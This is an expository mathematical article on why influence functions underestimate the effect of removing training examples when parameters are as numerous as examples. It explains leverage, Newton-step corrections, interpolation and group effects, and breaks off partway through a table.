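# The accuracy of influence functions when parameters are as numerous as training examples

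## What influence functions estimate and when a model counts as high-dimensional

An influence function estimates how a trained machine-learning model and its predictions would change if one example were removed from the training data. Retraining without the example would show the change directly, but doing so for each of 50,000 examples would mean training 50,000 models. The influence function avoids retraining by using a formula that needs only the trained model and its derivatives. Developers use these estimates to trace wrong predictions back to the training data behind them and to find mislabelled examples, and researchers have begun to compute them for large language models.

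Statisticians justified the influence function formula for models with few parameters and many examples. Many current models have about as many parameters as examples, or far more, and for these the formula tends to underestimate the effect of removing training examples. The size of the underestimate depends more on leverage, which measures how much the fit depends on single examples, than on the number of parameters.

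### From one example's weight to its removal

The theory starts from empirical risk minimisation, the usual recipe for fitting a model. Each of the $n$ training examples has a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on example $i$. Here $\theta$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and training consists in finding the list with the lowest total:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{j=1}^n \ell_j(\theta)+\lambda\, r(\theta)\Big].$$

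The term $\lambda\, r(\theta)$ is an optional penalty, usually on large parameter values, and adding it is called regularisation. Let $\hat\theta_{-i}$ be the minimiser of the same expression without $\ell_i$. The difference $\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta$ is the leave-one-out effect on the parameters. Most users care about the resulting change in a prediction or in the loss on a test example, which is also called a leave-one-out effect.

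The estimate uses a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient $g_i=\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives of example $i$'s loss, and it gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, including the penalty, at $\hat\theta$. It describes the curvature of the training loss. In a direction where the curvature is large, a small change in the parameters increases the training loss a lot, so the data tightly constrain the parameters in that direction.

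Now give example $i$ a weight $w$, with $w=1$ for the original data and $w=0$ for removal, and write $\theta(w)$ for the resulting minimiser. At a minimum the gradient of the total is zero:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla\ell_j(\theta(w))+w\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(w))+\lambda\nabla r(\theta(w))=0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $w$ gives

$$H_w\,\theta'(w)+\nabla\ell_i(\theta(w))=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'(w)=-H_w^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(w)),$$

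where $H_w$ is the Hessian of the weighted loss at $\theta(w)$. At $w=1$ everything on the right comes from the model already in hand, and the slope is $-H^{-1}g_i$. Nothing so far is approximate, provided that the losses are twice differentiable, that training has reached the minimum and that $H$ is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction.

The approximation enters in the last step. Removal takes $w$ all the way from 1 to 0, and the influence function assumes that the slope at $w=1$ holds for the whole distance:

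$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;H^{-1}g_i.$$

Many papers average the losses instead of summing them. Removing an example then means changing its weight by $-1/n$, which gives the same estimate. To estimate the group removal effect, which is the effect of removing a set of examples, one adds the estimates for the individual examples.

A model with one parameter shows how the last step introduces error. Suppose we fit the mean of ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 10, by minimising the sum of half the squared distance to each. The fit is $\hat\theta=1$. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so $H=10$, and the outlier's gradient is $1-10=-9$. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the outlier changes the mean by $-0.9$. The actual change is $-1$, because the remaining numbers are all 0. As the outlier's weight $w$ falls to 0, $H_w$ loses the outlier's curvature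 and drops from 10 to 9, so the mean moves towards 0 at an increasing rate. The influence function underestimates the change because it is a linear estimate, which assumes a constant rate.

### Two approximations in one score

In practice the score is usually about a test example's loss $\ell_0$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, obtain it by the chain rule:

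$$\ell_0(\hat\theta_{-i})-\ell_0(\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla\ell_0(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

This formula contains a second linear approximation. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. One extrapolates the parameters from an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight to its full removal, and the other treats the test loss as a linear function of the parameters. Either can fail without the other. If the quantity of interest is a linear regression's prediction, which is linear in the parameters, all of the error comes from the extrapolation.

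Linearising the loss often causes little error for a fresh test example, since deleting one training example out of many moves the prediction only a little. The error can be larger for the removed example's own loss, because its prediction can move a lot once the model is no longer fitted to it. Koh and Liang use an example's influence on its own loss, called self-influence, to decide which emails in a spam dataset a person should check for wrong labels.

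Forming and inverting $H$ takes on the order of $nd^2+d^3$ operations, which is infeasible with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang instead solve for $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_0(\hat\theta)$ once per test example, using iterative methods that only multiply the Hessian by vectors, and then take the inner product with each training gradient. Where $H$ has negative or near-zero curvature in some direction, they damp it by adding a constant to its diagonal before inverting. Unlike regularisation, which changes the trained model and therefore the true effect of removal, damping changes only the estimate, so it can add an error of its own.

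### The Newton step

Since the missing curvature is what bends the path, an obvious repair is to take it out of the Hessian first. Newton's method, a standard way to minimise a function, moves from the current point by minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Apply it once to the loss on the remaining data, starting at $\hat\theta$. The full gradient there is zero, so the gradient of what remains is $-g_i$, and the step is

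$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\big(H-\nabla^2\ell_i(\hat\theta)\big)^{-1}g_i.$$

This is the influence function with the removed example's curvature subtracted. For the ten numbers it gives $-9/9=-1$, the right answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the Newton step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, because Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step. With other losses an error remains, because the curvature of the remaining data changes as the parameters move.

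The price is computation. One inverse Hessian serves every influence estimate, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each set of examples removed, and the estimate for a set is no longer the sum of the estimates for its members. (Rescaled influence functions, which add up single-example Newton steps, are a compromise between the two.)

Both formulas are decades old. Louis Jaeckel described the same first-order calculation in 1972 under the name infinitesimal jackknife. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) used the first derivative of an estimator to study how well it withstands small disturbances, and *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) proposed a measure of each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit. *Logistic regression diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) developed diagnostics for logistic regression.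 According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), Pregibon found a single Newton step remarkably accurate there. Machine learning researchers made little use of these methods until Koh and Liang showed in 2017 how to compute the estimates for large models.

### Leverage

Whether the influence function and the Newton step differ noticeably depends on how much of the curvature belongs to the removed example. In generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, that share is a single number. The loss on example $i$ depends on the parameters only through the score $x_i^\top\theta$, where $x_i$ is the example's feature vector, so its curvature is $c_i\,x_ix_i^\top$ for some number $c_i\ge 0$. For half the squared error $c_i=1$. For logistic regression $c_i=\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$, where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability. The leverage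 of example $i$ is

$$h_i=c_i\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i.$$

To first order, removing example $i$ shifts the parameters along $H^{-1}x_i$. The quantity $h_i$ is the fraction of the curvature in that direction that comes from example $i$, so it lies between 0 and 1. When $h_i$ is close to 0, the other examples determine the fit in that direction, and removing example $i$ barely changes the Hessian there. As $h_i$ approaches 1, almost nothing besides example $i$ constrains the parameters in that direction.

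In linear regression, the leverages are the diagonal entries of the hat matrix, which turns the observed labels into the fitted values (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Most Influential Subset Selection*). So $h_i$ is also the amount by which the fitted value for example $i$ changes when its own label increases by one unit. In that paper's worked example, the influence function gives its highest score to one point, but removing a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most.

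The leverages of a whole dataset cannot all be large, because their sum has a ceiling. Summing the definition over the examples gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n h_i=\mathrm{tr}\Big(H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,x_ix_i^\top\Big)\le d,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a penalty the inner sum is $H$ itself, the product is the $d\times d$ identity matrix, and the total is exactly $d$. A convex penalty adds curvature to $H$ that no example supplies, which can only lower the total. This total is the model's effective degrees of freedom, and dividing it by $n$ gives the average leverage, which is therefore at most $d/n$. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples the average is at most 0.001, and for a typical example it makes no practical difference which of the two Hessians one inverts. With 5,000 parameters and the same data it can be as high as 0.5.

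Whether a model counts as high-dimensional depends on its ratio of parameters to training examples, not its size. Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining on a classifier of handwritten digits with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, a ratio of 0.14 even before its penalty lowers the effective number of parameters. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, by Cook and Weisberg, used a far smaller problem with a higher ratio, 0.42, from 10 parameters and 24 examples. Statisticians with 24 examples could compute exact answers, so the approximation's error mattered little to them. The error is harder to avoid when a model has a high ratio and takes too much computation to retrain repeatedly. This easily happens when developers freeze a neural network and fit only a final classifier on its output features. Koh and Liang's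 dog-or-fish image classifier is an example, with 1,800 training images and the 2,048 features that Rubinstein and Hopkins list for the same task.

A low ratio of parameters to examples limits only the average leverage. *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models* (2022) shows that, in a regression with $d$ linearly independent predictors and no prior, at least one example has leverage of $d/n$ or more. A few examples can have much more. In one case study, Koh and Liang predicted hospital readmission from 127 features of about 20,000 patients, after deliberately leaving only four young children in the training data. The ratio is below 0.01. Yet in an unpenalised least-squares fit, a yes-or-no feature present in only four examples would give each of them a leverage of at least a quarter, because no other patient's data bear on its coefficient. The model would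 therefore behave like a high-dimensional one for those four patients, even though it has few parameters relative to the number of examples.

### The proportional regime and the effect of a penalty

The classical theory of influence functions holds $d$ fixed while $n$ grows to infinity. As Cui (2026) explains in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, average leverage then shrinks to zero, and the influence of a data point, suitably scaled, converges to a fixed function of that point alone. To describe larger models, theorists use the proportional regime, in which $n$ and $d$ both grow while their ratio stays fixed. Without a penalty, a model with half as many parameters as examples has an average leverage of 0.5 at every size, so adding data doesn't lower it if the number of parameters grows in proportion. The classical convergence also fails, and Cui notes that the influence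 of one example then depends in an intricate way on all the other training examples.

No real dataset grows to infinity, so one could treat a problem with 2,000 examples and 1,000 parameters as an early point on either path. The proportional regime is the more informative idealisation here because it keeps the average leverage at its actual value, whereas the classical limit sends it to zero.

Once a model has a penalty, though, $d/n$ can badly overstate how high-dimensional it is. Take the ridge penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, which adds the same curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. If the data supply curvature $s_1,\dots,s_d$ along the principal directions of the loss, the effective degrees of freedom are

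$$\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{s_k}{s_k+\lambda}.$$

A direction counts as nearly one full parameter when $s_k$ is much larger than $\lambda$, and as almost none when $s_k$ is much smaller, because the penalty then determines the coefficient and each example has little effect on it. Directions in which the data have no component count as exactly zero, so leverage remains meaningful when $d$ exceeds $n$. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) observe that, in the limit of large $\lambda$, the Hessian no longer changes when examples are removed.

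Zou and colleagues give figures for simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples, for instance $d=1{,}000$ and $n=500$. The effective degrees of freedom were $0.344d$ with $\lambda=0.01$ and $0.023d$ with $\lambda=10$. Dividing by $n$ gives average leverages of about 0.69 and 0.05. Both models have the same number of parameters, but with $d=1{,}000$ the heavily penalised one is only about as flexible as an unpenalised model with 23 parameters, and Zou and colleagues class it as low-dimensional.

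They draw that line using the ratio of effective degrees of freedom to $d$. This works in their simulations, where $n/d$ never changes, but it is a poor guide elsewhere. Each leverage is at most 1, so the effective degrees of freedom cannot exceed $n$. With a hundred parameters per example, their ratio would be at most 0.01, even if the model fitted every training point almost perfectly and every leverage were close to 1. Dividing by $n$ instead avoids this problem because it gives the average leverage.

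## The exact error in linear and ridge regression

With squared loss, the leverage of a training example gives the exact error of the influence estimate for removing it. One Newton step gives the true effect of the removal. The influence estimate differs from that step only in using the inverse Hessian computed with the example instead of the one computed without it, and the Sherman–Morrison formula converts one into the other.

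### The factor 1 − h

Take half the squared error as the loss, and let $r_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ be the residual, the gap between example $i$'s label and its fitted value. The gradient is then $g_i=-r_ix_i$. The Hessian is $H=X^\top X+\lambda I$, where the rows of $X$ are the feature vectors and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, or zero for ordinary linear regression. Removing example $i$ subtracts $x_ix_i^\top$ from $H$. The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

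$$(H-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}=H^{-1}+\frac{H^{-1}x_ix_i^\top H^{-1}}{1-x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i}.$$

For squared loss $x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$ is the leverage $h_i$, so the denominator is $1-h_i$. Now multiply both sides by $g_i$. Since $g_i$ is a multiple of $x_i$, the last term becomes $h_i/(1-h_i)$ times $H^{-1}g_i$, and the sum is

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=\Big(1+\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}\Big)H^{-1}g_i=\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}.$$

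The true parameter change is the influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$. In the example of the ten numbers, each number has a leverage of 0.1, and dividing the estimate of $-0.9$ by 0.9 gives the true change of $-1$. Predictions and single coefficients are linear in the parameters, so the same factor applies to them. For one removed example the influence function therefore gets the sign right and the size too small, unless the leverage or the effect is zero. (With other losses the factor only converts the influence estimate into the Newton step.)

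Statisticians have known this formula since the 1970s. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the missing leverage term as previously overlooked, because machine learning papers had treated influence functions as accurate for linear models. For ridge regression, the formula also requires that $\lambda$, the coefficient on the penalty when the losses are summed, stays the same after the removal.

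Removing example $i$ changes its own prediction by $-h_ir_i/(1-h_i)$, so its residual grows from $r_i$ to $r_i/(1-h_i)$. The true parameter change is therefore $-H^{-1}x_i$ times the example's residual under a model trained without it. The influence function instead uses $r_i$, the residual from the full training run. An example with high leverage pulls the fit towards its own label, which makes its training residual small. Its influence score is therefore lower, even though its effect on the fit was large.

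### The average underestimate

The influence function captures a share $1-h_i$ of the true effect of example $i$. Without a penalty the leverages sum to $d$, so the average share over the whole dataset is exactly $1-d/n$, however unevenly the leverage is spread. For 1,000 training examples this gives:

| Parameters $d$ | Average leverage | Average share of the effect captured | True effect divided by estimate, at average leverage |
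|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 50% | 2 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 10% | 10 |

These figures, like the other worked numbers that follow, are arithmetic from the formulas and not measurements, unless a source is named with them.

How far single examples depart from the average depends on the features. For an unpenalised regression whose other examples have Gaussian features centred at zero, Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derive the distribution of an example's leverage. Their result implies that when $n-d$ is large the correction is close to

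$$\frac{1}{1-h_i}\approx 1+\frac{D_i}{n-d},$$

where $D_i$ is the example's squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the spread of the features in each direction. The average of $D_i$ is $d$. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, an example at the average squared distance needs a correction of 2 and an example at twice that squared distance needs 3. With 900 parameters the corrections are 10 and 19. With 10 they are 1.01 and 1.02, so unusual examples need hardly more correction than typical ones.

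### Reversed rankings

Many users of influence scores look only at the ranking. If every example had the same leverage, all the estimates would be too small by the same factor and the ranking would be right. Unequal leverage can reverse it. Suppose example A has an influence estimate of 1.0 and a leverage of 0.1, while example B has an estimate of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.8. The estimates rank A first, but the true effects are $1.0/0.9=1.11$ for A and $0.5/0.2=2.5$ for B, so B's effect is more than twice A's. With the same leverages, B's true effect would be larger than A's for any estimate of B above about 0.22.

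These numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues prove that reversals exist for a wide class of datasets. They let the labels follow a linear rule exactly, except at two examples with errors of different sizes, and consider the prediction at a weighted average of those two points. Whenever the two leverages differ, some ratio between the errors makes the influence function rank the wrong example first. Since they choose the labels and the test point to produce the failure, the theorem does not establish how common it is in real data. It does show that a high correlation between estimates and true effects does not guarantee a correct ranking at the top of the list, which matters to anyone looking for the most influential example.

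### The removed example's own loss

Self-influence scores contain a second error because they treat the loss as linear. If the loss is the squared residual, an example with a residual of 1 and a leverage of 0.8 has a loss of 1. Removing the example from the training data raises its residual to $1/(1-0.8)=5$ and its loss to 25, a change of 24.

The influence function estimates that the prediction moves by $h_ir_i=0.8$. Multiplying this by 2, the slope of the squared loss at a residual of 1, gives an estimated change in loss of 1.6. The Newton step correctly gives a movement of 4, but multiplying it by the same slope gives only 8, while the true change is 24. The better Hessian therefore removes a factor of five from the error, and the remaining factor of three comes from the curvature of the loss.

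Dorseuil and colleagues give the general formulas for ordinary least squares:

$$\underbrace{2r_i^2h_i}_{\text{influence}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{2r_i^2h_i}{1-h_i}}_{\text{linearised Newton}}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{r_i^2(2h_i-h_i^2)}{(1-h_i)^2}}_{\text{exact}}$$

As the leverage $h_i$ approaches 1, the influence estimate is about $2(1-h_i)^2$ times the true change, and the linearised Newton estimate is about $2(1-h_i)$ times the true change. At a leverage of 0.99, the estimates are about 0.02% and 2% of the true change, respectively.

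The second error is avoidable in this setting, because getting the new loss from the corrected residual, as $r_i^2/(1-h_i)^2$, takes no more computation than linearising it. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) reach a compatible result for the average leave-one-out loss of least squares in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*. Their first-order formula is wrong even though it divides by $1-h_i$. Their second-order formula recovers the exact loss, assuming $n$ is large enough for $n$ and $n-1$ to be interchangeable.

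### Models that fit every training point

When $d$ exceeds $n$, a linear model can usually match every training label exactly (interpolation). Ordinary least squares then has infinitely many solutions and a Hessian with no inverse. Ridge regression avoids both problems, and as its penalty tends to zero, it converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest norm. In this limit, the influence function's estimate of the effect of removing a training example tends to zero, even though the actual effect generally does not.

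The algebra is easiest with the $n\times n$ matrix $K=XX^\top$, which holds the inner products between the examples' feature vectors. Assume that $K$ is invertible, meaning that no example's features are a linear combination of the others'. The vector of residuals is $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, where $y$ holds the labels, and $1-h_i$ is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Both shrink to zero along with $\lambda$. In their ratio, though, $\lambda$ cancels, which gives the formula for the leave-one-out residual in *Ridge Regularization* (2020):

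$$\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}=\frac{\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y\big]_i}{\big[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ii}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the right-hand side is still well defined. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) uses this limit to compute the leave-one-out error of the smallest-norm solution, and extends it to kernel regression, in which a similarity function replaces the inner products. If the model has an unpenalised intercept, $K$ must first be centred.

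The influence estimate of the parameter change is $-H^{-1}x_ir_i$. As the penalty vanishes, $H^{-1}x_i$ stays finite and $r_i$ goes to zero, so every influence estimate goes to zero. The true effect goes to zero only for an example whose label the other examples already predict perfectly. Damping does not help, because it changes only the matrix, and the gradient that the matrix multiplies is zero at interpolation.

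The true and predicted changes are easy to compute when the examples' feature vectors are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $K$ is then the identity matrix, and each label determines the coefficient along its own example's features. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$, an example with label 1 has a fitted value of $1/1.01=0.990$. Removing the example lowers this prediction to 0, a change of $-0.990$. The influence function predicts a change of $-0.0098$, about 1% of the true change. In general, it predicts a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the true change, which rises to half with a penalty of 1 and 91% with a penalty of 10.

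Almost all of the missing 99% of the change happens as the example's weight approaches zero. After a fraction $t$ of the weight has been removed, the parameters have moved by $t/(1-th_i)$ times the influence estimate. In the orthonormal case with a penalty of 0.01, the prediction has moved 1% of the way to its final value when half the weight is gone, 8% when nine tenths is gone, and only halfway when 99% is gone. A flexible model keeps fitting an example at almost any positive weight because nothing else in the data constrains the parameters in that direction. The influence estimate extrapolates from the slope at full weight, which is correct but very small.

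In linear and ridge regression, removing an example has exactly the same effect on the parameters as changing its label to the prediction of a model trained on the other examples. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, note that the first-order estimate instead corresponds to changing the label to the current model's prediction. In an interpolating model, that prediction already equals the label, so the estimate is zero even if removing the example would change the parameters.

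They call the disappearance of the estimates interpolation collapse. They measured it by using influence to predict how a model responds when one training label changes, rather than when an example is removed. With kernel ridge regression on 2,000 simulated examples, they compared the predicted shifts with those from refitting, on a scale where 1 is perfect and predicting no change scores about 0. Influence scored 0.131 with a penalty of 0.1, $-0.062$ with 0.001 and $-0.002$ with $10^{-6}$. The model's exact sensitivity to its labels, which leaves out the residual, scored 1.000 at every penalty. They point out that influence was never designed to measure sensitivity to labels, but the residual vanishes in the same way in both uses.

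Influence estimates can be far too small and still rank the examples correctly. With orthonormal features, every estimate shrinks by the same factor, so the order is correct even when the estimates are about a hundredth of the true effects. In general, for a small penalty $\lambda$, the share of the true effect that an estimate captures is about $\lambda$ divided by the squared distance between the example's features and the nearest linear combination of the other examples' features. If that squared distance is 1 for one example and 4 for another, a penalty of 0.01 leaves 1% of the first effect and 0.25% of the second. Under interpolation, the estimates therefore shrink most for the most isolated examples, which can then rank below examples that matter less.

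*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) gives the zero-penalty limit for a kernel matrix $K$ of any rank. The formula changes form at full rank, where interpolation begins, but the two forms agree in the limit as the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ goes to zero, so nothing changes abruptly when $d$ passes $n$.

### Removing several examples at once

For a group $S$ of $k$ examples, a matrix takes the place of the leverage. Let $X_S$ hold the group's feature vectors and $r_S$ its residuals, and define the $k\times k$ matrix $M_S=X_SH^{-1}X_S^\top$. Its diagonal entries are the leverages of the members. The off-diagonal entries are cross-leverages, which say how much one member's fitted value changes when another member's label increases by one unit. The same kind of algebra as before gives the exact group removal effect, which Hu and colleagues state for predictions in linear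 regression:

$$\hat\theta_{-S}-\hat\theta=-H^{-1}X_S^\top(I-M_S)^{-1}r_S.$$

The influence function replaces $(I-M_S)^{-1}$ with the identity matrix. Rescaled influence functions correct each example separately and add the results, which keeps the diagonal of $M_S$ but drops the cross-leverages.

Cross-leverages can matter a lot when examples are duplicated. If two identical examples each have a leverage of 0.4, their cross-leverage is also 0.4. Together they supply 0.8 of the curvature in their shared direction, so their joint effect is $1/(1-0.8)=5$ times the influence estimate for the pair. Dividing each example's estimate by $1-0.4$ increases it by a factor of only 1.67, which gives a third of the true effect.

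The gap arises because removing one copy increases the effect of removing the other. If the influence estimate for each copy is 1, removing the first changes the model by 1.67. After that removal, the second copy's leverage rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and its residual grows by two thirds, so removing it changes the model by a further 8.33. The total change is 10, compared with an influence estimate of 2.

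For $c$ identical copies, Hu and colleagues show that the joint effect divided by the effect of removing one copy is

$$\frac{c\,(1-h_i)}{1-c\,h_i},$$

which grows without limit as $h_i$ approaches $1/c$. This means that a group can behave like a single high-leverage example even though no member has high leverage. A hundred copies with a leverage of 0.009 each supply 0.9 of the curvature in their direction. The single-example correction is then less than 1%, and the joint effect is ten times the influence estimate.

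Taking more terms of the Taylor expansion in the examples' weights improves the estimate only slowly. Hu and colleagues show that each extra order adds the next term of the series $I+M_S+M_S^2+\dots$. The influence function keeps only the first term. For the two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each, the series is $1+0.8+0.64+\dots$, which sums to 5, and a second-order estimate reaches only 1.8.

Cross-leverage can also make the effect of removing a group smaller than the single-example correction implies. Suppose two examples each have a leverage of 0.4, with equal residuals and a cross-leverage of $-0.3$, so that they pull the fit in opposing directions. Removing one halves the residual of the other. The effect of removing both is 1.11 times the influence estimate, while the single-example correction gives 1.67 times, which is 50% too large. For a particular prediction, even the uncorrected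 influence estimate for a group can be too large, which never happens with a single example.

Picking the examples with the largest individual effects can therefore miss the most influential group, even when those effects are known exactly. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen either because similar examples amplify each other's effects or because the effects of the chosen examples partly cancel. The method is guaranteed to work when every cross-leverage is zero, but a single non-zero cross-leverage can make it fail.

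## What the theorems prove for convex models

For losses other than squared error, dividing an influence estimate by $1-h_i$ gives the Newton step, which only approximates retraining. Using leverage to measure the influence function's error in logistic regression, for example, therefore requires a proof that the Newton step is close to the retrained model. Theorists have proved this in two settings. In the proportional regime, the influence function misses a fixed share of the effect, however much data there is. When $d$ is far below $\sqrt n$, its error is already small, and theorists have worked out how fast it shrinks.

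### The theorem for the proportional regime

Zou and colleagues study generalised linear models with a penalty, under four main assumptions:

- The feature vectors are independent Gaussian draws whose variance in any direction is at most a constant divided by $d$. This keeps the length of a feature vector bounded as $d$ grows.
- The loss is convex and twice differentiable, and neither the loss nor its derivatives grow faster than some power of the label and the score.
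- The penalty is a sum of smooth functions, one per parameter, and has at least a fixed amount of curvature in every direction (strong convexity).
- Extreme labels are rare.

Their theorem concerns the change in loss on a fresh test example when one training example is removed:

$$\underbrace{\nabla\ell_0(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}g_i}_{\text{influence estimate}}=(1-h_i)\underbrace{\big[\ell_0(\hat\theta_{-i})-\ell_0(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{true effect}}+\text{remainder}.$$

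Up to powers of $\log n$, the remainder is of order $1/n$ and the true effect is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, these are roughly 0.0001 and 0.01, so the factor $1-h_i$ from linear regression carries over almost unchanged for a typical example.

The true effect is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, but the remainder is negligible only if the effect is about that large. Zou and colleagues state that the effect is this large for the squared, logistic and Poisson losses, but they omit the detailed analysis. Some examples raise a given test loss and others lower it, so a few will have almost no effect on it, and for those the remainder can be larger than the effect.

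Ridge regression and ridge-penalised logistic regression satisfy the conditions on the loss and the penalty. Unpenalised models do not, because nothing guarantees a minimum curvature. The lasso also fails them, because it penalises the absolute values of the parameters, which are not differentiable at zero.

### Adding one example back

The theorem belongs to a line of work based on a leave-one-out technique, which physicists call the cavity method. One trains the model without example $i$ to get $\hat\theta_{-i}$, then adds the example back and works out where the minimum moves. Because $\hat\theta_{-i}$ is independent of $x_i$, quantities such as $x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i}$ are easy to analyse. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (El Karoui, 2013) used the technique to find how far regression estimates lie from the true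 parameters when $d/n$ stays fixed.

Cui restates the resulting formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta\approx H_{-i}^{-1}x_i\,\ell_i'(s_i),\qquad s_i=x_i^\top\hat\theta .$$

Here $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to its score, and $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data plus the penalty. Since $g_i=\ell_i'(s_i)\,x_i$, this is the Newton step, except that it evaluates the curvature at the retrained parameters instead of the original ones.

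Multiplying by $x_i^\top$ gives an equation for the example's own score:

$$s_i\approx s_{i,-i}-\gamma_i\,\ell_i'(s_i),\qquad \gamma_i=x_i^\top H_{-i}^{-1}x_i,$$

where $s_{i,-i}$ is the score under the model trained without the example. For squared loss, this reproduces the earlier relation between the training residual and the leave-one-out residual. For logistic regression, suppose that $\gamma_i=4$ and that a model trained without the example gives it a score of $-2$, which is a probability of 0.12 for its correct label. The equation then puts the score at 0 once the example is included, a probability of 0.5. Removing the example moves the score by $-2$. The Newton step gives $4\times(-0.5)=-2$. The example's leverage is 0.5, so the influence function gives $-1$.

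Here the curvature of the removed example $i$ changes a lot, from 0.25 at a score of 0 to about 0.10 at a score of $-2$. This doesn't make the Newton step less accurate, because the step's Hessian leaves that example out. The Hessian does include the other examples, but in many dimensions their feature vectors are nearly at right angles to the parameter shift, so each score changes by only about $1/\sqrt d$ and each curvature stays almost the same. The loss on the remaining data is therefore close to quadratic along the shift, and Newton steps are exact for quadratics.

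To turn this into a proof, El Karoui uses a short lemma. If the loss has curvature of at least $\tau$ in every direction and everywhere, then any point where the gradient has length $\epsilon$ lies within $\epsilon/\tau$ of the minimum. It is therefore enough to guess the minimum and show that the gradient there is small. (The finite-sample proofs further on use the same device.)

Zou and colleagues start from a companion paper's result that the Newton step's error in the parameters is of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, and convert it into an error in the test loss. The features of a fresh test example are independent of the parameter error, so taking their inner product shrinks the error by another factor of about $\sqrt d$, to order $1/n$. Treating the test loss as linear adds an error of the same order, because the test score changes by about $1/\sqrt n$ and the linearisation error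 grows with the square of that change. So of the two approximations in an influence score, only the extrapolation to full removal causes a lasting error in this regime. The theorem does not cover self-influence, the effect of removing an example on its own loss, because the removed example's features are not independent of the parameter error.

The companion paper, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), by the same five authors, nevertheless calls a single Newton step unreliable in the proportional regime, even for one removed example. It concerns machine unlearning, in which a developer updates a model as if some data had never been in the training set and adds random noise to hide any remaining difference from a retrained model. Two Newton steps were reliable under the paper's certification standard. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning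 in High Dimensions*, found one step sufficient under a different standard, designed for Gaussian noise. The two standards differ in how well the difference has to be hidden. An error that is too large for one definition of unlearning can still be negligible in an influence score.

### Why the leverage does not vanish

A factor of $1-h_i$ matters only if $h_i$ stays away from zero. Zou and colleagues give a heuristic argument that it does for squared loss. The leverage $h_i$ is at least the squared length of $x_i$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If each feature has variance $1/d$, the squared length is almost certainly above one half. The largest eigenvalue stays bounded when $n$ and $d$ grow together, because the curvature from new examples spreads over new directions. If $d$ were fixed, the curvature would add up in the same few directions and the lower bound on $h_i$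 would fall to zero.

This does not follow from the theorem, because its assumptions bound the variance of the features only from above. They therefore allow features so small that the penalty dominates and every leverage vanishes. The theorem would still hold in that case, but it would imply that the influence function is accurate.

El Karoui's result gives a more exact answer for regression with a ridge penalty. When the features have variance 1, the definition of leverage makes the average leverage equal to $d/n-(\lambda/n)\,\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1})$. In the proportional regime the trace settles at a fixed number $v$, and one of the two equations in his theorem then determines it:

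$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{1}{1+c_i v}\Big]=1-\frac dn+\frac{\lambda}{n}\,v .$$

The left-hand side is the average of $1-h_i$, in other words the average share of the effect that the influence function captures. Without a penalty the equation reduces to the share $1-d/n$ found for linear regression. With one, it can be solved by hand for squared loss, where $c_i=1$:

| $d/n$ | $\lambda/n$ | Average leverage | Average share captured |
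|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
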